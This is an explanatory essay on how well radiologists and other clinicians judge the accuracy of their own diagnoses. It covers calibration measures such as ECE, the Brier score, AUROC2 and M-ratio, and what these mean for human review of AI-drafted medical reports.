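# How well human experts judge their own accuracy, and what that means for human oversight of AI

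## What human oversight of AI assumes about the expert

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The paper divides oversight into monitoring the system's output and intervening when something has to change. In medicine and other expert fields, the AI system usually proposes an answer, and a qualified person, the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects it.

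Suppose an AI system reads a chest X-ray from a patient who has had a cough for a month. It drafts a report stating that the lungs are clear, but it has missed a small nodule partly behind a rib. The draft has the same wording and assured tone as the drafts for the forty healthy patients before it. A radiologist with a queue waiting opens it beside the image and has to sign it or change it. If she signs, the mistake enters the patient's record under her name.

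That mistake is an unflagged error, meaning a wrong answer that the AI system gave without signalling doubt. If the system had attached a low probability to its answer, or passed the case to a human, the radiologist would have known to spend more time on that case. Without such a signal, she can catch the error only by reading the image herself.

Software that drafts radiology reports is close to routine use. Imaging Technology News reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has granted its Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but is not itself permission to sell. Harrison.ai announced in November that its own drafting software had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*,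 2026).

The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* covers one large chest X-ray study in which evaluators found something missing in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of reports written by radiologists. Several evaluators rated the same reports, so these percentages are rough guides and not shares of patients. Still, the AI in that study missed things about as often as radiologists, who would be responsible for catching its omissions. The percentages don't show whether the AI and the radiologists missed the same things, which would affect how many of the AI's omissions radiologists could catch.

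### The oversight assumption

Human oversight of AI assumes that the expert will notice what the AI missed. Johann Laux, an Oxford researcher on AI oversight, said in a University of Oxford podcast (2026) that a trained radiologist or oncologist should also check the AI's recommendation, because we want people "to look over the shoulder of the AI system". According to the review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, oversight in hospitals mostly means that radiologists review and edit the AI's output before it enters the record and stay responsible for the final reading.

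In *Understanding the AI Wave* (2025), written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Biro and Salvador describe the clinician's job as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer, "the final filter". They add that this arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, and that this assumption does not always hold. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the same assumption "fragile" because it requires clinicians to care for patients and reliably correct a complex system at the same time.

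There are decent reasons to make the assumption anyway. The expert knows the field, has often met the patient, and may have information that the software never received. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges that operators have caught automated systems' mistakes. But the same paper finds it ironic that organisations bring in AI to overcome human imperfections and then appoint those same imperfect humans to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983 about industrial control rooms, where engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

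Bainbridge's irony does not settle the matter, because a system that beats the radiologist on average can still make mistakes that she would see at once, if its weak spots differ from hers. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers it mistaken to assume that automated systems will hand over to a human when a case is beyond them, or that a system's defects will be obvious to the person watching. Both assumptions fail in the X-ray case, because the system did not hand the case over and the nodule is hard to see.

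### Three abilities

To correct the draft report, the radiologist has to judge her own reading of the image, notice that the AI's reading is wrong, and decide which one to use. These tasks draw on different information, though people tend to group them together as "expertise" or "judgement".

Judging one's own answer is a form of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. People express this judgement as confidence, a stated probability or rating that an answer is correct. For example, a radiologist might report being 80% sure that an X-ray shows no nodule. If about 80% of the answers she gives with that confidence are right, her confidence is well calibrated. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review evidence that people often notice their own mistakes without being told. They suggest that both confidence and the sense of having made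 a mistake come from processing that continues after the decision, in the same mental systems that made it.

If that is right, people judge an answer by drawing on the experience of having produced it, and the radiologist has no such experience of the AI's answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, similarly say that metacognition depends on privileged access to one's own thoughts, which nobody has to another's. People judging someone else's answer rely on outward cues, such as how long the person took to reply, but a finished AI draft shows no pauses. Its tone is a poor guide too, since large language models (the kind of AI that produces such text) seldom express uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this may be because the models are trained to suit human raters, who tend to mark down hesitant answers.

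To notice the AI's error, a radiologist must either find the nodule it missed or know the kind of image on which the software fails. Even then, a reviewer can notice a possible error and not report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish a person's sensitivity to errors from their readiness to report one on a given amount of evidence. For example, two radiologists may see the same faint shadow, but only one may consider it worth reporting.

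An expert whose reading of an image differs from the AI's must choose between the two. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes relying on a system as weighing belief in its accuracy against confidence in oneself. Good calibration helps the expert judge her own accuracy, but she also needs a good estimate of how often the AI is right on similar images, which self-knowledge can't provide. In an experiment consistent with this, reported in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), bringing people's self-confidence into line with their accuracy improved their use of AI advice only in some respects.

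An expert's decision to override an AI also depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious of cancer. The disagreement is on the screen, so the doctor doesn't have to detect it. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and if the AI was right, the doctor faces liability for a late diagnosis. A doctor could be quite sure the nodule is a cyst and still order the biopsy. Oversight also depends on the reviewer's working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what reviewers need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output,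 authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, can impair both noticing errors and deciding what to do about them. The joint radiology statement *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* distinguishes errors of omission, where the human fails to notice or disregards the tool's failure, from errors of commission, where the human accepts the machine's answer despite evidence against it. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that if the AI is right most of the time, radiologists may stop verifying its output or come to trust it over their own judgement. This need not be laziness, because a radiologist who has seen forty correct drafts from the AI has good grounds to expect the next one to be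 correct, and so she checks it less carefully.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even very experienced experts. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI system had suggested the wrong category. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong often, so the drop may be a different size in a working clinic.

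Most of the evidence on experts concerns how well they judge their own answers. The typical study gives clinicians a vignette, a written patient case with a known correct answer, and asks for a diagnosis and a confidence rating. No AI takes part. Oversight needs the other two abilities, and there the evidence on experts is much thinner. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They found 22, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers. (A search on terms like "over-reliance" probably passes over some medical studies that use other words, so the true picture may be a little better.)

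A reviewer's final answer alone shows little about how she reached it. If she is right and the AI is wrong, she may have caught the error, or she may have decided before seeing the AI's result. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends.

### Two uses of the human baseline

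A human baseline is experts' measured performance on a task, which researchers use as the standard for judging an AI system. In discussions of oversight, it serves two purposes that are easy to confuse.

Experts' judgment of their own accuracy can serve as a standard for AI systems, by testing whether a system's confidence tracks its accuracy as well as an expert's does. Steyvers and Peters compare people and language models this way, using the same measures for both. The comparison is fair because the person and the model each judge their own answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems against a list of cognitive abilities, has separate entries for confidence calibration and for noticing errors when they occur.

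Human oversight can also serve as a safeguard, which assumes that the expert can catch what the AI misses. An AI system leaves fewer errors unflagged when its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives conditions under which such a system helps its user more than a more accurate one whose confidence is less informative. But this concerns how many errors reach the expert without a warning, and leaves open whether she will catch them.

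An example with invented numbers shows how much the two uses can differ. A radiologist and an AI system separately read the same 100 X-rays and decide whether each shows a nodule. The radiologist is 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 54 of them right. She is 60% sure of the other 40 and gets 24 right. She is therefore perfectly calibrated, with 78 correct answers overall. The AI is 90% sure of every answer and gets 85 right. It is more accurate than she is, but its confidence is five points too high and is the same for its wrong answers as for its right ones. If the radiologist is the yardstick for how well confidence matches accuracy, the AI falls short.

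Now she becomes the reviewer, and the AI's 15 errors, all unflagged, are hers to catch. Suppose the answers overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 75 | 3 |
| Radiologist wrong | 10 | 12 |

She made the same mistake as the AI on 12 of its 15 errors, so their answers agree and she has no reason to look again. They disagree on 13 X-rays, the 3 remaining errors and 10 that the AI got right. Suppose she was 60% sure of her answer on all 13. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she catches none of its errors. If she always keeps her own, she corrects 3 errors but replaces 10 right answers with wrong ones, so the final score falls from 85 to 78. To do better, she would have to tell the 3 from the 10, and her confidence doesn't help because it is the same on all of them.

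Her calibration has not gone anywhere. Of the 40 answers she gave at 60%, 24 are still right. But of the 13 that the AI's answer contradicts, only 3 are right, which is 23%. Her confidence was accurate about her own answers taken alone, and it became a bad guide once there was a second answer to set against them. (A real reviewer might look again at the disputed X-rays and find something new. That would be a matter of detecting errors, and her calibration score would not have predicted it.)

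An expert who judges her own accuracy poorly can still catch every error an AI makes. Suppose she reads 100 X-rays, is 99% sure of each answer, and gets 78 right, while the AI gets 85 right. If her 22 mistakes all fall on X-rays that the AI read correctly, she has the right answer for each of the AI's 15 errors and is confident enough to overrule it every time. But she would also overrule it on the 22 X-rays she misread, so she would correct 15 errors and introduce 22 new ones.

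## How to measure whether confidence tracks accuracy

Suppose two experts each diagnose 100 cases without seeing anyone else's answers, and each gets 80 right. Expert A says she is 80% sure every time. Expert B says she is 95% sure on 70 cases and gets 65 of them right. She says she is 75% sure on the other 30 and gets 15 right. Researchers have several measures of how well experts judge their own accuracy, and Expert A scores better on some while Expert B scores better on others.

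### Overconfidence and the calibration curve

The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Expert A's mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so her overconfidence is zero. Expert B's accuracy is also 80%, but her mean confidence is (70 × 95% + 30 × 75%) / 100 = 89%, so she is overconfident by 9 percentage points.

The subtraction only works if people state their confidence as a probability. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) notes that medical assessments often use labels such as "somewhat confident" instead. These ratings can't show overconfidence because there is no set rate at which a "somewhat confident" doctor should be right.

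An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose expert C is 90% sure on 50 cases and gets all 50 right, then 70% sure on another 50 and gets 30 right. Her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, but both confidence levels she gave were ten points off. A calibration curve would show this. To draw one, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, calculates the share of right answers in each group, and plots that share against the confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the line mean overconfidence.

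Expert B's curve has two points. When she is 95% confident, she is right 93% of the time, but when she is 75% confident, she is right only 50% of the time. So she knows which cases are doubtful but badly underestimates how doubtful they are.

Calibration curves from experiments have often fallen below the diagonal. In typical results from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure, and about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on those answers.

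Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, by averaging the gaps without regard to their direction:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total. Expert B's ECE is 0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 25 = 9 points, the same as her overconfidence, because her confidence is too high in both groups. Expert C has an ECE of 10 points and an overconfidence of zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which used ECE as its main measure, also describes a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. This is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group, or 25 points for expert B.

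ECE depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If people can state any number from 50% to 100%, the researcher has to sort their answers into bins, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin. With a single bin from 70% to 90%, expert C's ECE would be zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that the number of bins is a critical choice and that the method has an inherent bias.

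Chance is one source of bias in ECE, and in small studies it tends to make well-calibrated people look worse than they are. A perfectly calibrated doctor who gives 20 answers at 80% confidence will get exactly 14 or exactly 18 right about a quarter of the time, and either result puts her ten points off. Because ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, good luck in one group of answers never offsets bad luck in another.

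Expert A scores perfectly on every measure so far, but she only needed to know her average accuracy to do so. Her confidence doesn't help distinguish the cases she gets right from the ones she gets wrong.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened, squares it, and averages over all answers:

Brier score = mean of (f − c)²

The Brier score is the average of (f − c)² across all cases, where f is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Expert A states 80% confidence in every case, so her 80 right answers contribute 80 × 0.2² = 3.2 and her 20 wrong ones contribute 20 × 0.8² = 12.8. Her score is the total, 16, divided by 100 cases, or 0.16.

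For expert B, the 95% answers contribute 65 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95² = 4.675, and the 75% answers contribute 15 × 0.25² + 15 × 0.75² = 9.375. The total is 14.05, or 0.1405 per case. Her score is better than expert A's even though she is overconfident.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that explain why. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, suggest that his method may interest people who study metacognition:

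Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − cₖ)², where fₖ is the confidence in group k and cₖ is the share of right answers. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good.
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − c̄)², where c̄ is overall accuracy. It is large when some confidence levels go with much higher accuracy than others.
- Uncertainty = c̄ × (1 − c̄). It depends only on the share of answers that were right.

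Expert B loses 0.019 through miscalibration and gains 0.039 through resolution. The table also includes AUROC2, another measure of resolution, which the next part explains.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 9 points |
| ECE | 0 | 9 points |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0191 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0386 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1405 |
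| AUROC2 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Expert B's weakness is also easier to fix. If someone tells her that she is right 50% of the time when she says "75%" and 93% of the time when she says "95%", and she relabels her answers to match, the reliability term falls to zero and her Brier score falls to 0.121. Relabelling can't help expert A, who gives every answer the same confidence.

The total score depends heavily on how hard the cases are. An expert who gets 95% of easy cases right and always says she is 95% confident has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than expert B's, even though she cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones. A difference in Brier scores between two hospitals may therefore be due more to differences in their patients than in their doctors.

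### AUROC2 and the second opinion

AUROC2 is the probability that an expert was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Expert B has 80 right and 20 wrong answers, which make 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She was more confident in the right answer in 65 × 15 = 975 pairs, less confident in it in 15 × 5 = 75, and equally confident in both answers in the other 550. Her AUROC2 is therefore (975 + 550 / 2) / 1,600 = 0.78. Expert A's pairs are all ties, which gives an AUROC2 of 0.5, no better than chance.

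AUROC2 gets its name from another way to calculate it. For each cut-off on the confidence scale, a researcher plots the share of right answers rated above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers rated above it. AUROC2 is the area under the curve. Fleming and Lau prefer it to plain correlations between confidence and accuracy, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings distorts the correlations.

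Now suppose a hospital can pay for second opinions on 30 of each expert's 100 cases. Expert B sends the 30 on which she was 75% sure, and these contain 15 of her 20 errors. Expert A has no basis for choosing, so she sends 30 at random, which contain 6 errors on average. If the colleague who gives the second opinion is always right, the number of correct diagnoses rises from 80 to 95 for expert B and from 80 to 86 for expert A.

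Colleagues make mistakes too, and the cases expert B finds hard are probably hard for them as well. If a colleague also gets only half of these cases right, the second opinions won't improve her score. Referring the cases she is unsure about can get most of her errors reviewed, but it doesn't make the reviewer more likely to judge them correctly.

This is roughly why the medical education researchers Eva and Regehr, as Fraundorf and colleagues recount, think doctors rarely need to know their overall level but do need to recognise the particular case where they should slow down. Fraundorf and colleagues think both abilities are probably valuable, and the example supports them. Suppose the hospital's rule is "send every case on which you are less than 70% sure". Expert B then sends nothing, although she is no more accurate than a coin toss on 30 of her cases. A quota needs only a good ranking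 of cases, but a fixed threshold also needs experts' stated confidence to match their accuracy.

AUROC2 does not measure calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. That person's AUROC2 is a perfect 1, but if she got 80 of 100 answers right, she would be overconfident by almost 20 percentage points.

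Like the Brier score, AUROC2 varies with difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing data from two-choice tasks. On average, AUROC2 was more than two standard deviations higher in the easiest conditions than in the hardest. Difficult cases give a doctor weaker evidence on which to base her confidence, so a lower AUROC2 on those cases doesn't necessarily mean she has become worse at judging her own accuracy.

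### d', meta-d' and the M-ratio

Allowing for difficulty requires a measure of task performance in the same units as the measure of self-knowledge. Signal detection theory supplies one for yes-or-no tasks. It assumes that each X-ray gives the radiologist some amount of evidence for a nodule, which varies randomly but is higher on average when a nodule is there. She says "nodule" whenever the evidence passes her personal cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d':

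d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A radiologist's hit rate is the share of X-rays with a nodule on which she reports one, and her false alarm rate is the share of clear X-rays on which she reports one. Her d' is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. With a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, her d' is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A colleague with rates of 93% and 31% also has a d' of about 2. The two are equally good at telling X-rays with nodules from clear ones, but the colleague uses a lower cut-off for reporting a nodule.

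Meta-d' works backwards from the confidence ratings. An ideal observer, who bases her confidence on all the evidence behind her decision, would produce a predictable pattern of ratings for any given d'. The researcher finds the d' whose predicted pattern best fits the ratings that the real person gave, and that value is her meta-d'. Dividing it by her actual d' gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency:

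M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

A radiologist with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.4 has an M-ratio of 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. In Rahnev's tests, the M-ratio removed most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrected. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Servajean and Servajean report that when two language models were compared on different tasks, one had the higher M-ratio and the other had the higher AUROC2.

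The method suits laboratory tasks better than clinics, though. It assumes a choice between two answers, while a diagnosis may have dozens of candidates. It also assumes that all the cases are about equally hard. When they aren't, as with expert B, the M-ratio can rise above 1, the ideal value. If her 100 cases were yes-or-no questions, half of the patients had the disease, and her accuracy and confidence were the same for sick and healthy patients, her d' would be 1.68 and her meta-d' about 2.6, for an M-ratio of about 1.5.

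Her cases are a mixture of 70 fairly easy ones and 30 on which she is guessing, and she can tell which are which. Her confidence never varies within either group, so within each group it doesn't distinguish her correct answers from her wrong ones. A high M-ratio from a varied set of patients is therefore difficult to interpret. Part of it may reflect an ability to recognise hard cases, which is useful but isn't what the ratio was designed to measure.

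The M-ratio is also a noisy measure of any one person. Rahnev compared people's M-ratios from different days, using a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.16 when he calculated each M-ratio from 50 answers, and still only 0.42 when he used 400. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that people's M-ratios changed a good deal from one test to the next. A study with a few dozen vignettes can still estimate a group's average, but its results are too noisy to show which of two radiologists judges their own accuracy better.

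### Are people really overconfident?

Koriat and colleagues describe results in which people were 90% confident but only 75% accurate. Results like these made overconfidence a textbook fact about human judgement, but other researchers then argued for years over how much of it the experiments themselves had produced.

In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. If this effect holds, an experimenter can produce overconfidence or underconfidence by choosing harder or easier questions.

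Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that experimenters had been doing something like this unintentionally. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a cue and base their confidence on how often it has worked. For example, a person asked which of two West German cities is larger may know only that one has a football team in the top division. That city was the larger one in 91% of such pairs, so someone who picks it and reports 91% confidence will be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is), and a quiz full of exceptions makes people look overconfident even when their confidence matches how often the cue usually works.

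To test this, they gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The 25 cities were chosen at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' average confidence was 66.7%, but they answered 52.9% correctly, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the city questions, their overconfidence was close to zero. When the students said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on general knowledge and 90.8% of the time on cities.

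Critics replied that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) tested this by comparing 95 results from selected questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population. Mean confidence was 73% in both cases. Accuracy was 64% on selected questions, an overconfidence of 9 points, and 72% on random ones, an overconfidence of 1 point. Among hard sets matched for accuracy at about 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

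So difficulty is not the whole explanation, and people's general tendency to overrate their knowledge looks much weaker than the textbooks suggested. People still overrate themselves on misleading questions, where their confidence stayed at 73% while their accuracy fell. The review left out subjects in which people had extensive professional experience, so we can't tell from it how far this holds for doctors. But it gives a reason to ask how researchers choose their vignettes, because a set of instructive or tricky cases is also selected.

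Random error can also distort a calibration curve, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994. Suppose a doctor's real chance of being right is 90% on 100 cases and 70% on another 100. She knows which are which, but carelessly says "70%" on 20 of the 90% cases and "90%" on 20 of the 70% cases. Of the 100 answers she gives at "90%", 86 are then right, and of the 100 at "70%", 74 are right. Her curve shows overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 70%, although she judged her own accuracy perfectly.

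Her mean confidence and her accuracy are still both 80%, so in this example random error tilts the curve without creating overall overconfidence. Random error can shift the average when many answers are near one end of the scale, which usually runs from 50% to 100% in a two-choice quiz. Someone who is guessing should say 50%, so any error can only raise their stated confidence. On very easy questions, where people should say close to 100%, error mostly lowers it. This is enough to produce a hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

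Luck adds to the apparent link between low accuracy and overconfidence, as Juslin and colleagues explain. Suppose four people all have a true accuracy of 75% and all report 75% confidence, but on a short test two score 80% and two score 70% by luck. The low scorers now look overconfident by 5 percentage points and the high scorers look underconfident by 5, because the same luck affects both measured accuracy and measured overconfidence.

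Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own laboratory's data for the effects of the scale's endpoints and for this kind of luck. Before the correction, overconfidence fell 6 points for each 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell 2 points, with a margin of error that included both zero and a fall of nearly 5 points, so a real hard-easy effect remains possible. Without such corrections, a hard-easy effect is weak evidence of any bias in how people think.

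The cause of a gap between confidence and accuracy matters less to someone who has to act on the stated confidence. If a doctor's "90%" answers are right 75% of the time, a hospital that treats them as 90% accurate will send too few of them for a second opinion, whether the gap comes from bias or from careless use of the scale. Random error in the ratings also tends to hide resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than create it. People's real sense of which answers are right may therefore be somewhat better than their ratings suggest.

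People can be overconfident in their individual answers without overestimating their total score. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked the students, after every 50 questions, how many they thought they had got right. On general knowledge, where the students were overconfident by 13.8 points question by question, their estimated totals were on average only about 1 too low. On the cities, where their confidence in each answer was about right, their estimated totals were about 9 too low. The proposed explanation is that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, and a total by how they usually do in quizzes. Similarly, the 52 physicians in Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, were overconfident by 8.9 points case by case but underestimated their overall score by 9.6 points.

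Overconfidence about single answers therefore doesn't show that people overrate their general ability. The same caution applies to Kruger and Dunning's well-known claim that the least competent people are also the least aware of their incompetence, which rests on one overall rating from each person. Fleming and Lau note that a single rating can't show whether a poor performer is reluctant to give herself a low mark or can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. To find out, a researcher would need her to rate her confidence in each answer.

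## How well clinicians know when their diagnoses are right

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, covers 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students made a diagnosis and stated how confident they were in it. The studies come from general practice, emergency medicine, nursing, pathology, radiology and other fields, and 44 used written vignettes. Only 33 of the 77 analysed calibration, which is how well confidence matched accuracy. Another 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but didn't analyse calibration. The other 20 didn't measure accuracy, mostly because nobody could establish the correct diagnosis.

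In the 33 studies, confidence often failed to match accuracy. Some groups were overconfident and others, mainly trainees, were underconfident. The results are hard to combine into a single number because Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality, and the studies used different measures: 13 subtracted accuracy from confidence, 11 compared confidence in right and wrong answers, and 13 looked for a correlation.

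Aiyer and colleagues conclude from the studies they collected that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. For example, Heller, Saltzstein and Caspe found that extra details about a patient made doctors more confident even when the details had no diagnostic value.

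### Hard cases

In a 2013 vignette experiment by Meyer and colleagues, doctors were hardly less confident on difficult cases than on easier ones. Their confidence would have fallen more if they could sense how likely they were to be right. In the experiment, 118 general internists from across the United States each diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. They received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, the general test results and the definitive test. After each stage, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

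The internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, with average confidence ratings of 7.2 and 6.4 out of 10. If a rating of 6.4 means 64%, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. This conversion is rough because ratings on a 0-to-10 scale don't correspond to fixed probabilities. But accuracy was about nine-tenths lower on the harder cases while confidence was only one-ninth lower, and that difference is too large to be explained by how the scale is interpreted.

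Two hard cases are a tiny sample of medicine, though. If every internist diagnosed both, only about 14 of 236 answers were right, so these cases misled nearly everyone. They resemble the quiz question about whether New York or Rome is farther north. A doctor misled by such a case has no reason to lower her confidence, because the patient looks ordinary to her. Four vignettes can't show how often doctors meet such patients.

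Lakhlifi and colleagues designed their experiment partly to avoid this problem. They wrote 60 vignettes about patients with acute headaches and sent them to 52 physicians in France: 19 general practitioners, 18 emergency physicians and 15 neurologists. The physicians decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours or could safely wait. Half of the vignettes contained at least one red flag, a sign of a possibly dangerous cause, such as a stiff neck or a very sudden onset. Under the official guidelines, the right answer for those patients was "urgent". After each decision, the physicians marked their confidence on a line from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (complete certainty).

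The physicians got 78.6% of the decisions right and were 87.5% confident on average. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. The average gap of 8.9 points between confidence and accuracy is much smaller than in the 2013 experiment. Much of that difference probably comes from the difficulty of the cases, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

Within the headache vignettes, however, the physicians' confidence also failed to reflect some differences in difficulty. Typically, 58% of the physicians were right when a vignette contained a single red flag, compared with 87% when it contained none and 88% when it contained two or more. A single red flag was evidently easy to overlook or explain away. Yet the physicians' average confidence did not differ detectably between the three groups of vignettes.

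### What a four-point gap is worth

Lakhlifi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that physicians have "relatively good insight" into the accuracy of their decisions, by which they mean good resolution. The typical physician was 4 points more confident when she was right than when she was wrong, and this difference was too consistent across the group to be chance. The group's M-ratio was about 0.6, which is similar to results from laboratory experiments on perception but lower than usual for experiments on memory. The study mixed easier and harder vignettes, which can raise the M-ratio, so 0.6 may be slightly too high.

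The scale may also have hidden some of the physicians' ability to judge their own accuracy. They were right most of the time and usually rated their confidence high, so they had little room on the scale to show when they were more confident than usual.

Even so, a 4-point gap in confidence gives a physician little help in finding her errors. A typical physician in the study got about 47 of the 60 vignettes right and 13 wrong. Suppose her confidence averages 88% on the right answers and 84% on the wrong ones, and follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). If she asks for a second opinion whenever she is less than 86% sure, she refers about 27 cases, including 7 or 8 of her 13 errors. A random 27 cases would include about 6.

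If the standard deviation were only 4 points, the same rule would send about 24 cases for a second opinion, and those cases would include 9 of the 13 errors, compared with 5 if they were picked at random. The usefulness of a 4-point gap therefore depends on how much confidence varies for other reasons.

Both calculations assume a cut-off tuned to this physician's own averages. In a clinic she has only a sense of being fairly sure, and being 84% sure probably feels much the same as being 88% sure. Lakhlifi and colleagues question whether such small differences affect what physicians do. They want research on how much resolution a physician needs before she will reliably seek a second opinion or order another test.

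The physicians' confidence was also least helpful where mistakes do the most harm. Sending home a patient with a dangerous headache is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But the physicians were 84.2% confident on average when they wrongly judged that a patient could wait, and 81.7% when they wrongly judged a case urgent.

The finding that the physicians underestimated their overall score by about 10 points is less certain. It is hard to reconcile with their median estimate of that score, which the paper gives as 83.3%, higher than their actual accuracy.

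### Estimates for real patients

Researchers already know the correct diagnosis in a vignette, but with real patients they have to wait for a test result or for the illness to run its course. Dawson (1995), in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, reviewed studies in which doctors estimated the probability that their own patients had a disease or would die, and researchers compared the estimates with what turned out to be true.

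An estimate that a patient has a 90% chance of pneumonia works as a confidence rating for the answer "pneumonia", so calibration means the same here as before. The ROC area in these studies is the chance that a patient with the disease received a higher estimate than a patient without it. It measures how well doctors tell sick patients from healthy ones. Unlike AUROC2, it doesn't directly measure how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

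| What doctors estimated | ROC area | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Streptococcal sore throat in adults | 0.67 | Average estimate 62%, true rate 8% |
| Pneumonia in outpatients | 0.73 | Poor |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | 0.87 | Generally good, but too high between 30% and 70% |
| Death in hospital among intensive care patients | 0.83 to 0.90 | Varied |
| Survival for two and six months among seriously ill patients | 0.78 | Tended to overestimate deaths |

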